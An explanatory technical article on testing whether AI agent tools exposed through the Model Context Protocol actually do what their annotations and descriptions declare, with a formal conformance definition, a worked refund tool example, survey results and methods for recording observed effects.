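# Testing whether an AI agent's tools do what they declare

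## Agent tools, declared effects and what conformance means

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works on a task by calling tools, which are functions that read files, search the web, change records or move money. Without tools, a language model only produces text, so it can propose steps but the user has to open the calendar, create the ticket and send the email. *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026) describes this user as the model's hands. With tools, the model's output can change a customer's account directly, so it matters a good deal whether each tool does what its provider says it does.

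Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2024. In MCP, a server is a program that offers tools, and a client is the part of an AI application that connects to it. The current specification is dated 28 July 2026, and the project describes it as the largest revision since launch (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

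Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the specification's section on tools, describes how a tool call works. The client first asks the server for its list of tools. For each tool, the server returns a name, usually a plain-language description, and a schema specifying the arguments the tool accepts and their types. It may also return annotations describing the tool's behaviour and a schema for its results. The client passes all this to the model with the user's request. If the model selects a tool, it outputs the tool's name and arguments. The client sends these to the server, the server runs its code, and the result goes back to the model. The specification recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to refuse a call.

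The code never leaves the server during this exchange. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, call this a visibility gap and illustrate it with a tool described as a weather query. The code returns the weather, but it also saves the city in a usage history, updates the user's profile and reports the query to an analytics service. A developer may have added these extra steps for harmless reasons and never updated the description. The same researchers found some inconsistency in 9.93% of 19,200 tools, and neither the model nor the user can see such mismatches from the outside.

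Under the protocol, if a tool has a schema for its results, the server must return results that fit it, and the client should validate them. But the schema governs only the form of the results, so a payment tool could return a well-formed confirmation of a refund it never made or made twice.

Companies that review tools may not have the code either. OpenAI reviews MCP servers before listing them in its plugin directory, but it keeps the tool definitions and no copy of the server's implementation, according to its *Remote MCP server review requirements*. Calls go to the live server, so a developer's code change takes effect before any scan can detect it.

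### The four annotations

Annotations are the only standard machine-readable fields in which a server can declare a tool's effects. An effect here is any change a call makes outside its return value, or any contact it makes with an outside system. Four annotations concern behaviour, and each is true or false. The meanings and defaults below follow *mcp_types*, the type definitions in the Model Context Protocol's official Python library. The examples of client behaviour come from a March 2026 post on the protocol's blog by its maintainers.

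| Annotation | Meaning if true | Default | What a client may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | The tool does not modify its environment | false | If true, skip the confirmation dialog |
| destructiveHint | The tool may make destructive updates; if false, it only adds | true | If true, show a warning before the call |
| idempotentHint | Repeating a call with the same arguments has no additional effect on the environment | false | If true, retry after a failure |
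| openWorldHint | The tool may interact with an open-ended set of external entities | true | If true, scrutinise the output for untrusted content |

The second and third annotations apply only to tools that are not read-only. By default, a client should assume that a tool without annotations changes things, perhaps destructively, that it may do so again each time a call is repeated, and that it reaches the outside world. Many servers ship without annotations, and the maintainers report that clients vary in how strictly they follow the defaults.

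Some clients use the annotations to decide whether to ask the user for confirmation or whether to run calls in parallel. In Claude, read-only tools can run without a confirmation for each call and destructive tools always prompt the user, according to Anthropic's review criteria for connectors (the MCP servers in its directory). ChatGPT's developer mode treats every tool without readOnlyHint as a write action, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT Developer mode* states that write actions need confirmation by default. Vaughan (2026) reports in *MCP readOnlyHint in Codex CLI* that Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent, runs tools with a true readOnlyHint concurrently and the others one at a time, unless the server has declared that all its tools may run in parallel. A wrong readOnlyHint can therefore remove the user's chance to object, and in Codex CLI it can also cause two calls to write to the same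 record at the same time.

Both companies make annotations a condition of listing. Anthropic's *What is MCP?* attributes 30% of rejections to missing annotations. OpenAI also objects to incorrect ones. In *Clarification needed on rejection feedback*, a developer quotes a rejection made because a tool's annotations did not appear to match its behaviour. But Anthropic scans each submission automatically and lists it by default. Its reviewers run a functional test of every tool only for listings that the company escalates to a second tier.

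The protocol, Anthropic and OpenAI also differ on what the annotations mean. The protocol contrasts destructive updates with additive ones. Anthropic asks for destructiveHint on tools that "modify or delete data", which on its face covers any modification. OpenAI reserves it for irreversible outcomes, including sending a message that can't be unsent, although this deletes nothing. OpenAI also treats writing logs as a change that rules out readOnlyHint, and many tools that only look things up keep logs.

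OpenAI and Outreach, a sales software company, interpret openWorldHint in opposite ways. OpenAI wants it set to false for a tool that stays within a bounded private account, even if another company hosts the account. Outreach's documentation, *Tool Annotations*, sets it to true for every Outreach tool because they all reach Outreach's own backend. The same tool could therefore be given opposite values without either being a mistake, so a tester has to choose an interpretation before counting any result as a failure.

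### Hints and contracts

The four names include the word "hint" because nothing guarantees that an annotation describes its tool accurately. A server can declare `readOnlyHint: true` for a tool that deletes the user's files. The Model Context Protocol specification therefore requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. The type definitions contain a stronger warning that clients should never base decisions about tool use on annotations from untrusted servers.

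The people who designed the annotations argued about how clients should treat the ones they cannot trust. Justin Spahr-Summers, who co-created MCP, accepted during the review of the original proposal that the information would be very useful if a client could trust it, but asked what a client should do with a flag it could not trust. Basil Hosmer, who wrote the proposal, went further and said clients should ignore every annotation from an untrusted server, even a display title, and above all those that describe how the tool operates. The Model Context Protocol post describes the compromise that the specification adopted. Every annotation is a hint, clients distrust hints by default, and each client decides how much weight to give them based on what it knows about the server.

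The defaults support Hosmer's position more than the compromise suggests. They already assume the worst, so every value that departs from a default is a reason for the client to take fewer precautions, such as skipping a confirmation or a warning, retrying freely, or treating what comes back with less suspicion. A client that applies the defaults strictly gains no information from an untrusted server that repeats them, and takes a risk if it acts on any other value. But many clients do not apply the defaults strictly, so an explicit `destructiveHint: true` may still produce a warning that would otherwise not appear. The maintainers also point out that a policy engine (software that applies an organisation's rules to each call) can weigh a hint alongside other signals, so the hint need not be perfectly reliable.

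In the same post, the maintainers suggest that anyone proposing a new annotation ask whether it is a hint, which informs a decision, or a contract, which the system enforces. If an annotation is valuable only when it is true, they argue, its author is really asking for a contract, which belongs in the authorisation layer, the transport or the runtime. The rule is sensible, but readOnlyHint does not fit it well. The maintainers concede that the hint is of no practical use from an untrusted server, since skipping a confirmation only makes sense if one believes the hint. One of the main uses of annotations today therefore depends on their truth, which the protocol cannot establish.

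At present, users rely on trust in the server's author, which protects reasonably well against malice but does little when an honest developer's description is two versions out of date. Testing is useful because it checks what the tool does, whoever wrote it. The maintainers have set up an interest group to consider further annotations, but its charter on the Model Context Protocol site limits it to recommendations, and adding annotations would not show whether a tool's declarations are true.

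### A declaration to test: refund_charge

Consider an invented tool, refund_charge(charge_id, amount, key), which a shop makes available to its customer service agent. (The shop could not list it in Anthropic's directory, which accepts no connectors that transfer money.) The tool pays back part or all of a charge to the customer. Its declaration makes these commitments:

- A successful call creates a refund record for the amount and lowers the charge balance, meaning the part of the charge that is still refundable, by the same amount.
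- It changes nothing except the refund record and the charge balance.
- It contacts no outside system except the payment processor, the company that moves the money.
- It is idempotent under its key. The key is an idempotency key, a label that goes with the request so that the processor carries out repeats of it only once.

The annotations mostly follow from this. The tool has readOnlyHint: false and idempotentHint: true. It has destructiveHint: true because it overwrites a balance and sends money that the shop cannot simply take back. The author keeps the cautious default of true for openWorldHint, although one could argue for false on OpenAI's reading.

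The idempotency hint applies to repeated calls with the same arguments, and the key is one of those arguments. If an agent calls the tool again with the same charge and amount but a fresh key, it has made a new request, and a second refund is the correct outcome. The hint doesn't cover a call that reuses the old key with a different amount, so the tool's author would have to specify elsewhere what should happen.

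The four annotations cannot express most of this declaration. They cannot specify which two records may change or that the tool may contact only the payment processor. Those limits must go in the description or in a separate formal contract.

### Conformance

Whether a call conforms to its declaration depends on its arguments, x, and the state in which it runs, s, which includes the charge balance, the keys already in use and whether the processor is reachable. Most of s is hidden from the model. MCP no longer has protocol-level sessions, and a server that needs to keep state between calls is supposed to return a handle, such as a shopping basket ID, which the model passes back as an ordinary argument. The model receives the ID, but the basket's contents stay on the server.

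Three sets of effects are then enough for a definition:

- must(x, s) contains the effects that, according to the declaration, have to occur.
- may(x, s) contains all the effects that the declaration allows, including those in must(x, s).
- obs(x, s) contains the observed effects: those that the test harness, the program that sets up the state and makes the call, recorded.

The call conforms if

must(x, s) ⊆ obs(x, s) ⊆ may(x, s)

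where ⊆ means that every member of the set on the left is also a member of the set on the right. In words, everything that has to happen does happen, and nothing happens that the declaration does not allow.

Take the call refund_charge(ch_81, 20, k1), a refund of 20 dollars on charge ch_81 under the key k1. The same arguments produce quite different sets in different states:

| State before the call | must | may |
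|---|---|---|
| Balance 50, k1 unused, processor accepts | Refund record for 20; balance goes from 50 to 30; request to the processor | The same, plus further requests to the processor under k1 |
| Balance 30, k1 already used for this refund | Nothing | Requests to the processor under k1 |
| Balance 10, k1 unused | Nothing | Requests to the processor under k1 |

The middle row is the idempotency promise. A repeated call may contact the processor again, which will recognise the key, but the call must not change the record or the balance, or move any more money.

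The inclusion on the left catches missing effects. Suppose that in the first state the processor makes the refund and the tool returns a confirmation, but the code fails to lower the balance. The lower balance is in must but not in obs, so the call fails the check despite the confirmation. A later call could refund the same 20 dollars again under a new key.

The inclusion on the right catches undeclared effects. If the tool makes the refund correctly but also sends the customer's address to a marketing service, obs contains everything in must, but it also contains a contact that is not in may. Some faults break both inclusions. If the balance falls from 50 to 0, the required change is missing and a forbidden one has occurred.

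Neither inclusion is sufficient alone. A tool that does nothing satisfies the right-hand inclusion for every declaration. It also satisfies any combination of the four annotations, because each can only limit what a tool may do, not require it to do anything. So the obligations in *must* have to come from the description or a formal contract.

Shi and colleagues define inconsistency similarly. They count a tool as inconsistent if its claimed functionality differs from its actual functionality, or if its actual effects are not contained in the claimed ones. The second condition is a failure of the right-hand inclusion. Missing effects come under the first, in a category they call overclaimed functionality. Their example is a tool that claims to search local and cloud files but searches only the local ones. They also include descriptions too vague to establish what the tool does, such as "Process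 local files." For conformance, such vagueness is a problem with the declaration, because nearly any behaviour will conform if the may set contains nearly everything.

A tool as a whole conforms if the two inclusions hold for all permitted arguments in all states that it can meet. Testing involves calling the tool with some of those arguments in some of those states and comparing the observed effects with the declared ones. A proof covers every permitted argument and state through analysis of the code or a model of it, but someone who can only call the tool can rarely produce one. A sandbox or network controls can block effects at run time, such as the message to the marketing service during a real call, whether or not anyone has tested the tool, but they cannot supply a balance update that the code left out.

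## Turning a declaration into checks that can fail

To apply the definition of conformance, a tester has to fill in the sets must(x, s) and may(x, s), usually from no more than a few sentences of plain language supplied by the provider. Knowing how such descriptions go wrong in practice helps the tester choose checks, because a stated behavior that the code does not implement needs a different check from a change that the description leaves out.

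### How descriptions and code differ

Shi and colleagues studied 19,200 tools from 2,214 servers written in Python and sorted the inconsistencies into seven types, four about the tool's function and three about its side effects. They found each example below on a real server, and some of the tools fall under two types.

| Type | Description | What the code does |
|---|---|---|
| Misclaimed function | Gives local weather forecasts | Looks up exchange rates |
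| Overclaimed function | Requires the user's approval before submitting an order | Submits the order directly |
| Undeclared function | Echoes a message | Also returns a secret key from the server's environment |
| Ambiguous function | "Process some data." | Puts two inputs into a fixed sentence |
| Resource overconsumption | Returns a document's text | Also saves intermediate files, which accumulate |
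| State mutation | Saves generated code to a file | Also changes the file's permissions |
| Data leakage | Converts a PDF locally | Uploads the PDF to an external service |

DCIChecker compares each tool's description with its code, without running the tool. It finds where a server registers its tools and extracts each tool's name, schema and description. It then collects the function behind the tool, along with the project's own helper functions to a depth of three calls, and separately lists sensitive operations such as network requests and file deletions. The checker prompts a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, twice with the description and code, once to confirm that they are consistent and once to find an inconsistency. If both answers have the same label, including the same type of inconsistency, the checker accepts it. Otherwise, it gives the model both explanations in a third prompt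 and has it choose between them.

The procedure uses opposed prompts because a model's verdict depends on how the question is worded. The researchers labelled 400 pairs of descriptions and code by hand. The consistency prompt alone caught only 47.21% of the inconsistent pairs. The inconsistency prompt alone caught all of them, but about a fifth of its alarms were false. The full procedure caught 97.46% of the inconsistent pairs (recall), and 96.00% of its alarms were correct (precision).

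That recall is probably too high for the full dataset. The researchers sampled 200 pairs that the checker had called consistent and 200 that it had called inconsistent, but in the full dataset "consistent" verdicts outnumber the others by about eight to one. Five of the 200 "consistent" verdicts in the sample were wrong. If the same 2.5% of all 15,123 such verdicts are wrong, the checker missed about 380 inconsistent tools and its recall was closer to 83%. Five errors are too few to estimate the rate precisely, but the correction suggests that the published prevalence is, if anything, too low.

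The checker flagged 1,907 tools, the 9.93% already mentioned. They make up 11.20% of the 17,030 tools it could audit. Most of the tools it couldn't audit have no description. 35.00% of the servers had at least one inconsistent tool. The 183 servers with three or more account for 60.30% of all inconsistent tools, so one failure is a good reason to test the server's other tools more thoroughly.

Mismatched function accounts for 75.2% of the cases and undeclared side effects for 24.8%. Overclaiming, in which a tool does less than its description promises, makes up 35.40% on its own. A tester who looked only for forbidden changes would therefore miss many of the most common faults, although much of the discussion of tool safety concerns hidden side effects.

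Reading a tool's code can reveal a branch that a test might never trigger, such as an upload that happens only for large files. It also lets a reviewer assess a tool that deletes data without running it and losing any. But the code shows only what the program would attempt. DCIChecker puts a placeholder wherever the program computes an argument at run time, and it does not follow calls into external libraries. Whether a payment processor ignores a second request with the same key depends on the processor's own software, which is not in the server's repository. A remote server may also run a different version from the published one. Running the tool can settle such questions, but only for the calls and states that the tester tries.

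An earlier study, *Don’t believe everything you read* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026), used a looser comparison. It analysed 10,240 servers with a program called MCPDiFF, which traces chains of function calls through a server's code. The program uses a language model to summarise what the chains do and what the README and manifest files claim, then measures how much of the code's functionality the documentation covers. The documentation covered all of the functionality for 5,303 servers, between 80% and 100% for another 3,544, and less than 80% for the remaining 1,393 (13.6%). The documentation for one server, zerops-mcp, describes a read-only GitHub integration, but the server's code contains a function that modifies user information.

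The 13.6% isn't comparable with either of the later study's figures, because MCPDiFF scores whole servers by their README and manifest files, not individual tools by their descriptions. It also ignores overclaimed functions, which Li and colleagues consider harmless under their threat model. Shi and colleagues rebuilt MCPDiFF from its published method and found that it caught 90 of the 197 inconsistent pairs in their labelled sample, while DCIChecker caught 192. The comparison is somewhat unfair to MCPDiFF because DCIChecker's verdicts determined the sample.

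Li and colleagues also found that popular servers still need checking. Full matches fell from 53.5% of servers with fewer than ten GitHub stars to 29.1% of those with 1,000 to 9,999, perhaps because larger projects have more functions to document. The most severe mismatches, however, became rarer.

### A formula for each kind of claim

A check needs a condition that recorded facts can violate. Let s be the state before a call with arguments x, s′ the state afterwards and r the result the tool returns. The state s assigns a value s(l) to each location l, such as a database field, a file or a file's permissions. Let N be the set of locations the tester chooses to ignore, such as a request log. Then s′ ≈ s means that the two states agree at every location outside N.

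| Claim | Check |
|---|---|
| Read-only | s′ ≈ s |
| Non-destructive | s′(l) = s(l) for every l outside N that already exists in s |
| Idempotent | s″ ≈ s′, where s″ is the state after a second identical call |
| Closed-world | contacts(x, s) ⊆ A, where A is the set of systems that the declaration allows |
| Postcondition | If P(x, s) holds, then Q(x, s, r, s′) holds |
| Frame condition | s′(l) = s(l) for every l outside W(x, s) and N, where W(x, s) contains the locations that the call may change |
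| An error means nothing changed | If r is an error, then s′ ≈ s |

The top four rows correspond to the four MCP annotations, but only one value of each annotation produces a check that can fail: true for `readOnlyHint` and `idempotentHint`, and false for `destructiveHint` and `openWorldHint`. A tool with `destructiveHint: true` *may* make destructive updates, so it conforms whether or not it makes any. Of `refund_charge`'s four annotations, only `idempotentHint: true` can fail.

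The read-only check tests whether a tool changes anything, while the closed-world check tests whether it contacts the outside world. A web search can be read-only and still reach the outside world. The result of the non-destructive check depends on how finely the tester divides the state. If a whole file counts as one location, adding a line changes an existing value and the check fails. If each line is its own location, the same call only adds a new one, so the check passes.

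A tool can pass all four of these checks and still do harm. The echo tool that returns a secret key changes nothing, contacts nobody and behaves the same way on every call. Exposing the leak requires a postcondition that the result r contains the message and nothing else from the server.

A postcondition Q is a statement that must be true after the call if a precondition P was true before it. Computer scientists write this as {P} t {Q}, where t is the program or tool, and call it a Hoare triple after Tony Hoare, who introduced the underlying logic in 1969. For a refund of amount a, part of Q is that the new balance b′ equals b − a, where b is the old balance. The declaration should also require a to be positive, as a precondition, because if the tool accepts an amount of −20, the balance rises by 20 and b′ = b − a is still true.

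Postconditions don't cover most of what a tool could change. The equation b′ = b − a would hold even if the tool also deleted every other charge in the shop's database. A frame condition requires everything the declaration does not name to stay the same. It corresponds to the right-hand inclusion in the definition of conformance, except that W lists only where changes may occur, so the postcondition has to specify the new values. The tool that saves code to a file and also alters the file's permissions satisfies its postcondition but violates its frame condition. A tester can confirm a frame condition only for locations that the harness observes.

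The annotations do not include the commitment in the last row of the table, that an error means nothing changed, so providers have to make it explicitly. Suppose a refund tool lowers the customer's refundable balance, and the payment processor then refuses the payment. If the tool returns an error without restoring the balance, the customer can no longer claim money that the shop never paid. An agent that takes the error to mean "nothing happened" will not look for the damage. The commitment is reasonable for refusals, but tools cannot keep it for every error. If the request to the processor times out, the tool may be unable to determine whether the money moved, so it needs to report an unknown outcome separately.

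### Logs, caches and timestamps

Before using any of these formulas, the tester must decide what belongs in N. HTTP, the protocol browsers and web servers use to communicate, offers a precedent. Under RFC 9110, the HTTP standard reproduced in Varnish Cache's *rfc9110 Varnish source references*, a request method is safe if the client neither requests nor expects any change on the server. Most servers log every request, and a method is still safe even though the log might fill the disk and crash the server. Following an advertisement is also safe, although it often charges the advertiser's account.

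This definition is about responsibility. The client did not request the log entry, so the client is not accountable for it. The definition suits crawlers and browsers that fetch pages in advance, but a tester cannot use it alone, because the client did not request almost any unwanted effect. The standard covers the worst cases with a separate rule for website owners. If an address such as "page?do=delete" performs an unsafe action, the owner must disable that action for safe methods.

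Work on agent tools has not settled whether logging and similar bookkeeping count as changes. The readOnlyHint refers to the environment, not to what the client requested. OpenAI counts logs as changes, while DCIChecker skips calls to logging libraries as harmless. Li and colleagues illustrate an undeclared side effect with a profile query that also updates the user's last access time, which many developers would regard as bookkeeping.

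A workable rule is to ignore a location only if no later call, person or process will act differently because of its value. A last-access time can be ignored in some systems, but not in one where a nightly job deletes accounts that nobody has used for a year. A cache can be ignored if it only makes later calls faster, but not if it can supply an outdated balance. The tester should list the ignored locations before the run, because adding to the list afterwards can excuse almost any failure.

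### Three readings of "idempotent"

Jena's draft internet standard for idempotency keys begins with the mathematical idea of an operation that has the same result whether applied once or many times. For a tool, "the result" could be the state it leaves or the response it returns.

The first request to delete a record succeeds and the second often returns "not found", but the server is in the same state after each, as REST API Tutorial points out. RFC 9110 counts deletion as idempotent, so a client that loses its connection can repeat the request and rely on the same intended effect, "though the response might differ". The Model Context Protocol (MCP) hint also concerns the environment, not the response. Nuxt's *Annotations & input examples*, a guide to building MCP servers with the Nuxt web framework, marks a tool that deletes users as both destructive and idempotent. There is therefore good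 support for judging idempotence by state, and a tester should not fail a tool merely because its second response differs.

The response to a repeated call still matters to an agent. The July 2026 revision removed the means of resuming a broken response stream, and Model Context Protocol (2026) requires clients to issue the call again as a new request with a new ID. The server therefore cannot recognise the repeat by its request ID, so the idempotency key has to be among the tool's arguments. The model may also see only the second response. If that response is an error such as "already refunded", the model may treat the refund as failed and try again with a fresh key, which would pay the customer twice. A provider can prevent this by promising that a repeat returns the original confirmation. This promise is stronger than idempotentHint and needs its own check on r.

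There is also the matter of what happens between the two calls. Suppose an agent sets a customer's address to A, someone else changes it to B, and the agent's client then repeats the first call. Setting an address is idempotent if the repeat follows at once, but here it overwrites B. Write f for the call and w for any sequence of other calls. The two readings are then:

- **Immediate repeats:** f(f(s)) ≈ f(s)
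- **Repeats after other calls:** f(w(f(s))) ≈ w(f(s))

The address tool satisfies only the weaker condition. Deletion by name also satisfies only the weaker one if another user can create a record with the same name before the repeat arrives. The hint's wording does not specify which condition applies. A tool with an idempotency key should meet the stronger one, because the key is meant to let the service recognise an old request whatever has happened since. Services may not keep keys for ever, so the declaration should state how long the guarantee lasts.

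Repeating a call once is not always enough. A counter that the tester has placed in N may rise with each call and change the tool's behaviour at the fifth, for example by locking an account. Repeating the call several times in a row would reveal this fault and show that the counter did not belong in N.

### Where contracts come from

Someone has to supply P, Q, W and A. The easiest source is a set of effect labels, such as the MCP annotations, from which a program can derive checks. For refund_charge this produces exactly one check, as explained above. Providers can publish more detail in a tool's _meta field, which accepts custom namespaced keys. In their post on annotations, the MCP maintainers recommend this field for metadata that matters to one organisation running both client and server, and for trying out an idea before proposing it as a standard. Off-the-shelf clients will not act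 on a contract in _meta, but a test harness can read it.

Writing contracts by hand gives the most control but takes the most work. In *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026), a language model uses the tool definitions and the organisation's policy documents to draft a precondition on each tool's inputs and a postcondition on its outputs. People then correct the draft and go through the policy clause by clause to make sure that each enforceable rule about state changes has at least one specification that covers it.

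Soteria uses these contracts to plan an agent's tool calls and to prove, before any call, that the plan obeys the policy. The proof assumes that each tool's postcondition holds. During the run, a monitor compares the actual results with the postconditions. If one fails, the whole run stops, because the proof relied on a false assumption. He and colleagues report no violations of the policy specifications on 207 tasks. That result concerns the agent's calls and depends on the contracts being true, but the monitor detects a false contract only when a real call breaks it. Testing the tools beforehand would find some of these failures while they are still harmless.

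The contracts also vary in how much they specify beyond the return value. Soteria's example contract for a payment tool requires a positive amount and a valid payment method, and guarantees that the tool returns a confirmation ID. A tool that returned an ID without making the payment would satisfy it. The contract for a plan to cancel an airline reservation is better suited to conformance testing because it guarantees that the reservation is either cancelled or, if the policy forbids cancellation, unchanged.

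*ToolGate* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gives every tool a precondition and a postcondition, written as a Hoare triple. It keeps a record of facts that the agent may trust, each with a name, a value and a type. It offers the model only tools whose preconditions hold in this record, and adds a tool's result only if the result satisfies the postcondition. With GPT-5.2, ToolGate completed 45.45% of one set of repository management tasks, compared with 39.39% for the best alternative.

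But ToolGate's postconditions apply to the record and the returned result, not to the customer's account. If a refund tool pays the customer but returns a malformed confirmation, the system discards the confirmation, and the agent's record contains no refund even though the customer has the money. For conformance testing, Q therefore has to include the observed state s′.

*Contract2Tool* (Suresh Babu and Iyer, 2026) leaves the writing entirely to a model, which infers what each tool requires, what it produces, how risky it is and, optionally, what it costs. Suresh Babu and Iyer gave models increasing amounts of evidence, from the tool's name alone to its schema, documentation and traces of earlier calls. A trace includes the state before and after a call, so comparing the two can reveal an effect that the documentation omits.

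They evaluated the contracts on 100 synthetic tools and 102 tasks, using them to show an agent only the tools it needed for its next step. With contracts that Claude Opus 4.8 inferred from both documentation and traces, agents completed 98.0% of the tasks, compared with 99.0% with the benchmark's correct contracts. Average token use fell from 26,172, when the agent saw all 100 tools, to 2,528. The contracts were good enough for choosing tools, but testing requires more complete ones, because an agent can choose the right tool using a contract that omits a side effect.

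Inferring a contract from traces can also be circular. If a refund tool has always sent addresses to a marketing service, the inferred contract may list this as normal, and the tool will then pass. A tester can use such a contract to detect that the tool's behaviour has changed since the traces were recorded, but not that it was wrong from the start. To check a declaration, a tester should have the model draft the contract from the declaration alone, then compare it with the traces to find disagreements.

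Contract2Tool's format comes from classical planning, where a planner assumes that an action changes nothing beyond its listed effects. This assumption is called a frame condition, and a conformance test has to check it.

### The checks for refund_charge

The declaration of refund_charge leaves several points open, and its author has to settle them before testing begins. Suppose that the author decides as follows:

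- The tester ignores the request log and the time of last update on the charge.
- The refund record stores the idempotency key. The tool has to remember which keys it has used, and a separate table of keys would be a third change that the declaration does not allow.
- The amount must be positive and no greater than the balance.
- If the tool or the processor refuses a refund, the tool returns an error and nothing changes.
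- A repeat returns the original confirmation.
- The tool refuses a key that arrives again with a different charge or amount.

In the table, the call is refund_charge(c, a, k). The balance of charge c is b, the set of refund records is R, and the total the processor has paid out in its test account is m. A prime marks the value after the call. A valid new request has an unused key k and a permitted amount a, and the processor accepts it.

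| No. | Situation | Check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Valid new request | R′ contains one more record than R, for charge c, amount a and key k |
| 2 | Valid new request | b′ = b − a |
| 3 | Valid new request | m′ = m + a |
| 4 | Valid new request | The result is a confirmation that identifies the new record and the amount a |
| 5 | Every call | Apart from the new refund record, the balance of c and the ignored locations, every location in the shop's systems keeps its value |
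| 6 | Every call | The tool contacts only the payment processor, and every refund request carries k |
| 7 | Several immediate repeats | b, R and m keep the values they had after the original call |
| 8 | Repeat after refunds under other keys | b, R and m keep the values they had just before the repeat |
| 9 | Any repeat | The result is the original confirmation |
| 10 | Same charge and amount, fresh key, sufficient balance | Checks 1 to 4 hold again |
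| 11 | a ≤ 0, a > b, or the processor refuses | The result is an error; b′ = b, R′ = R and m′ = m |
| 12 | k arrives again with a different charge or amount | The result is an error; every balance, R and m stay the same |

Check 10 catches a mistake a developer might plausibly make, which is to recognise repeats by comparing the charge and the amount instead of the key. That tool would pass checks 1 to 9 but refuse the second refund when a customer returns two items of the same price on different days. Check 11 catches a tool that lowers the balance before the processor responds and doesn't restore it if the processor refuses the refund, a fault that successful refunds would not reveal.

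## Recording what a call actually changed

The checks for refund_charge compare values from before and after a call, such as the balances b and b′. The tool's response is the easiest place to look for them, but it is weak evidence because the code under test writes it.

MedAgentBench, a benchmark that tests AI agents on simulated patient records, is an extreme case. Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?*, found that when an agent sends a valid request to change a record, the benchmark replies that the request "executed successfully", although no code in the benchmark makes the change. Its developers documented this simplification in their paper, but nothing the agent reads mentions it. The grader relies on the same message, so the published success rates on tasks that involve changing records, which reach 71.33%, measure whether agents sent the right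 request, and no record changed in any of the runs.

A response can also be accurate but incomplete. The email company Postmark reported that someone had published a package called postmark-mcp under its name, built trust over 15 versions, and then added code that secretly sent blind copies of users' emails to an outside server. A blind copy does not stop the original email from arriving, so a truthful confirmation would not have made users suspicious. Postmark told users to check their email logs.

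### Snapshots and control runs

A tester can observe effects independently of the response as follows:

1. Reset the environment to a known state.
2. Take a snapshot of every location to be compared, and start any continuous recording, such as a network capture.
3. Call the tool.
4. Wait for delayed effects.
5. Take a second snapshot and stop the recording.
6. List the differences between the snapshots and the contacts in the recording.
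7. Do all of this again without the call, and subtract what happened anyway.

Bellibatlu and colleagues build a fresh environment for every test call, so that state left by one call cannot affect the next. The reset has to cover running processes as well as files. Dong, Du and colleagues (2026), in *DeltaBox*, point out that if a system restores only the files, a running process still holds data in memory that no longer exists on disk. For example, the server behind refund_charge might keep recently used keys in memory. If the harness restored only the database, the server would treat k1 as used even though no refund record contained it, and a correct tool would fail check 1.

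A reset can take longer than the call. According to Dong and colleagues, copying a directory takes between 100 milliseconds and 10 seconds, and restoring a virtual machine takes 120 to 700 milliseconds. Their system, DeltaBox, saves only what has changed since the previous checkpoint. Saving a state takes 10.83 milliseconds of work and restoring one takes an average of 1.86 milliseconds, which makes thousands of resets practical.

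Restoring a local snapshot cannot undo a request that has already left the machine, a limitation that *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (2025) acknowledges for its own rollback system. For refund_charge, the tester can avoid the problem by creating a new customer and a new charge in the payment processor's test account for each run.

*Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) describes a method for comparing the snapshots that was built to grade agents but works equally well for tools. It matches the rows of each database table by primary key, the field that identifies a row. A row was added if its key appears only in the second snapshot, deleted if its key appears only in the first, and changed if its key appears in both but the contents differ. The run fails unless every difference matches an expected change or involves only fields on a list of ignored ones, such as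 the time of last update. The method therefore enforces a frame condition on everything in the snapshot.

Some differences are artefacts of the comparison. Garfinkel, Nelson and Young note in *A general strategy for differential forensic analysis* that a simple comparison of file lists reports a renamed file as one deletion and one creation. A harness can detect the rename because the contents have the same hash, a short fingerprint computed from the data. *EvoUndo* (2026), a system for undoing changes that agents make to their own software, replaces identifiers that vary from run to run with fixed placeholders before it compares states. For refund_charge, the harness should give each identifier its own placeholder. If all refund IDs shared one placeholder, check 4 could no longer detect a confirmation that names the wrong refund.

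The snapshot may also be incomplete. The PostgreSQL database snapshots in *VeriEvolve* (2026) do not fully represent some kinds of object and some large tables, so a forbidden change there could go unnoticed. Even a complete snapshot may not show what a change means to callers. AgentDojo, another agent benchmark, has a tool for cancelling calendar events. According to the tool's description, a cancelled event will "no longer appear in the calendar". The tool sets the event's status to cancelled, which looks right in the database, but the tools that list events ignore the status and still return the event. Bellibatlu and colleagues found this fault by comparing the description with what the tools do. To catch such faults, a harness should also read the state through the tools that callers would use.

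The control run in step 7 separates the tool's effects from background activity. Let Δ(x, s) be the set of differences and contacts recorded in the run with the call, and Δ₀(s) the set recorded without it. Then

obs(x, s) = Δ(x, s) \ Δ₀(s)

where \ removes from the first set everything that also occurs in the second. The control run should start the server, log in and wait just as long, so that only the call is missing. *EnvOS* (2026), which tests agents on records that change during a task, uses a comparable control: it runs its test machinery on an irrelevant record to check that the machinery itself leaves the target answer alone.

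Careless subtraction can hide real effects. Suppose a background job raises a counter by 1 in the control run, and the counter rises by 2 in the run with the call. If the harness ignores every location that changed in the control run, it misses the tool's contribution. The harness should remove only changes that match in both location and value, and leave the rest for a person to examine. Background activity also varies, so a tester needs several control runs to learn what is normal.

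### What each channel records

Snapshots are one of several ways to observe a call. The table compares the main channels.

| Channel | Records | Misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| File-system difference | Files created, changed or deleted, and changed permissions | Reads, files that exist only between the snapshots, and anything off the disk | About 10 milliseconds to 10 seconds per snapshot |
| System-call trace | Reads, writes, new processes and connections, in order | What a remote service does, and processes outside the traced group | A few per cent more running time, and administrator access |
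| Database change log | Each committed change, including those later reversed | Reads, other databases, and which of several programs' calls caused a change | Storage and control of the database's settings |
| Network capture | The destination, time and size of each connection | The contents of encrypted traffic, and what the recipient does with them | Control of the network, and storage |
| Outside service's own records | What the service did with a request | Anything the service does not publish | A test account, and sometimes days of waiting |

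A system call is a program's request to the operating system, for example to open a file or a connection. A trace of these calls records what happens between snapshots. If a tool writes customer data to a temporary file, uploads the file and deletes it, the snapshots before and after are identical, but the trace contains every step. *AgentSight* (2025) collects such traces with eBPF, a mechanism for running small, verified programs inside the operating system's kernel. It also captures the text of encrypted traffic at the encryption library, before the library encrypts it.

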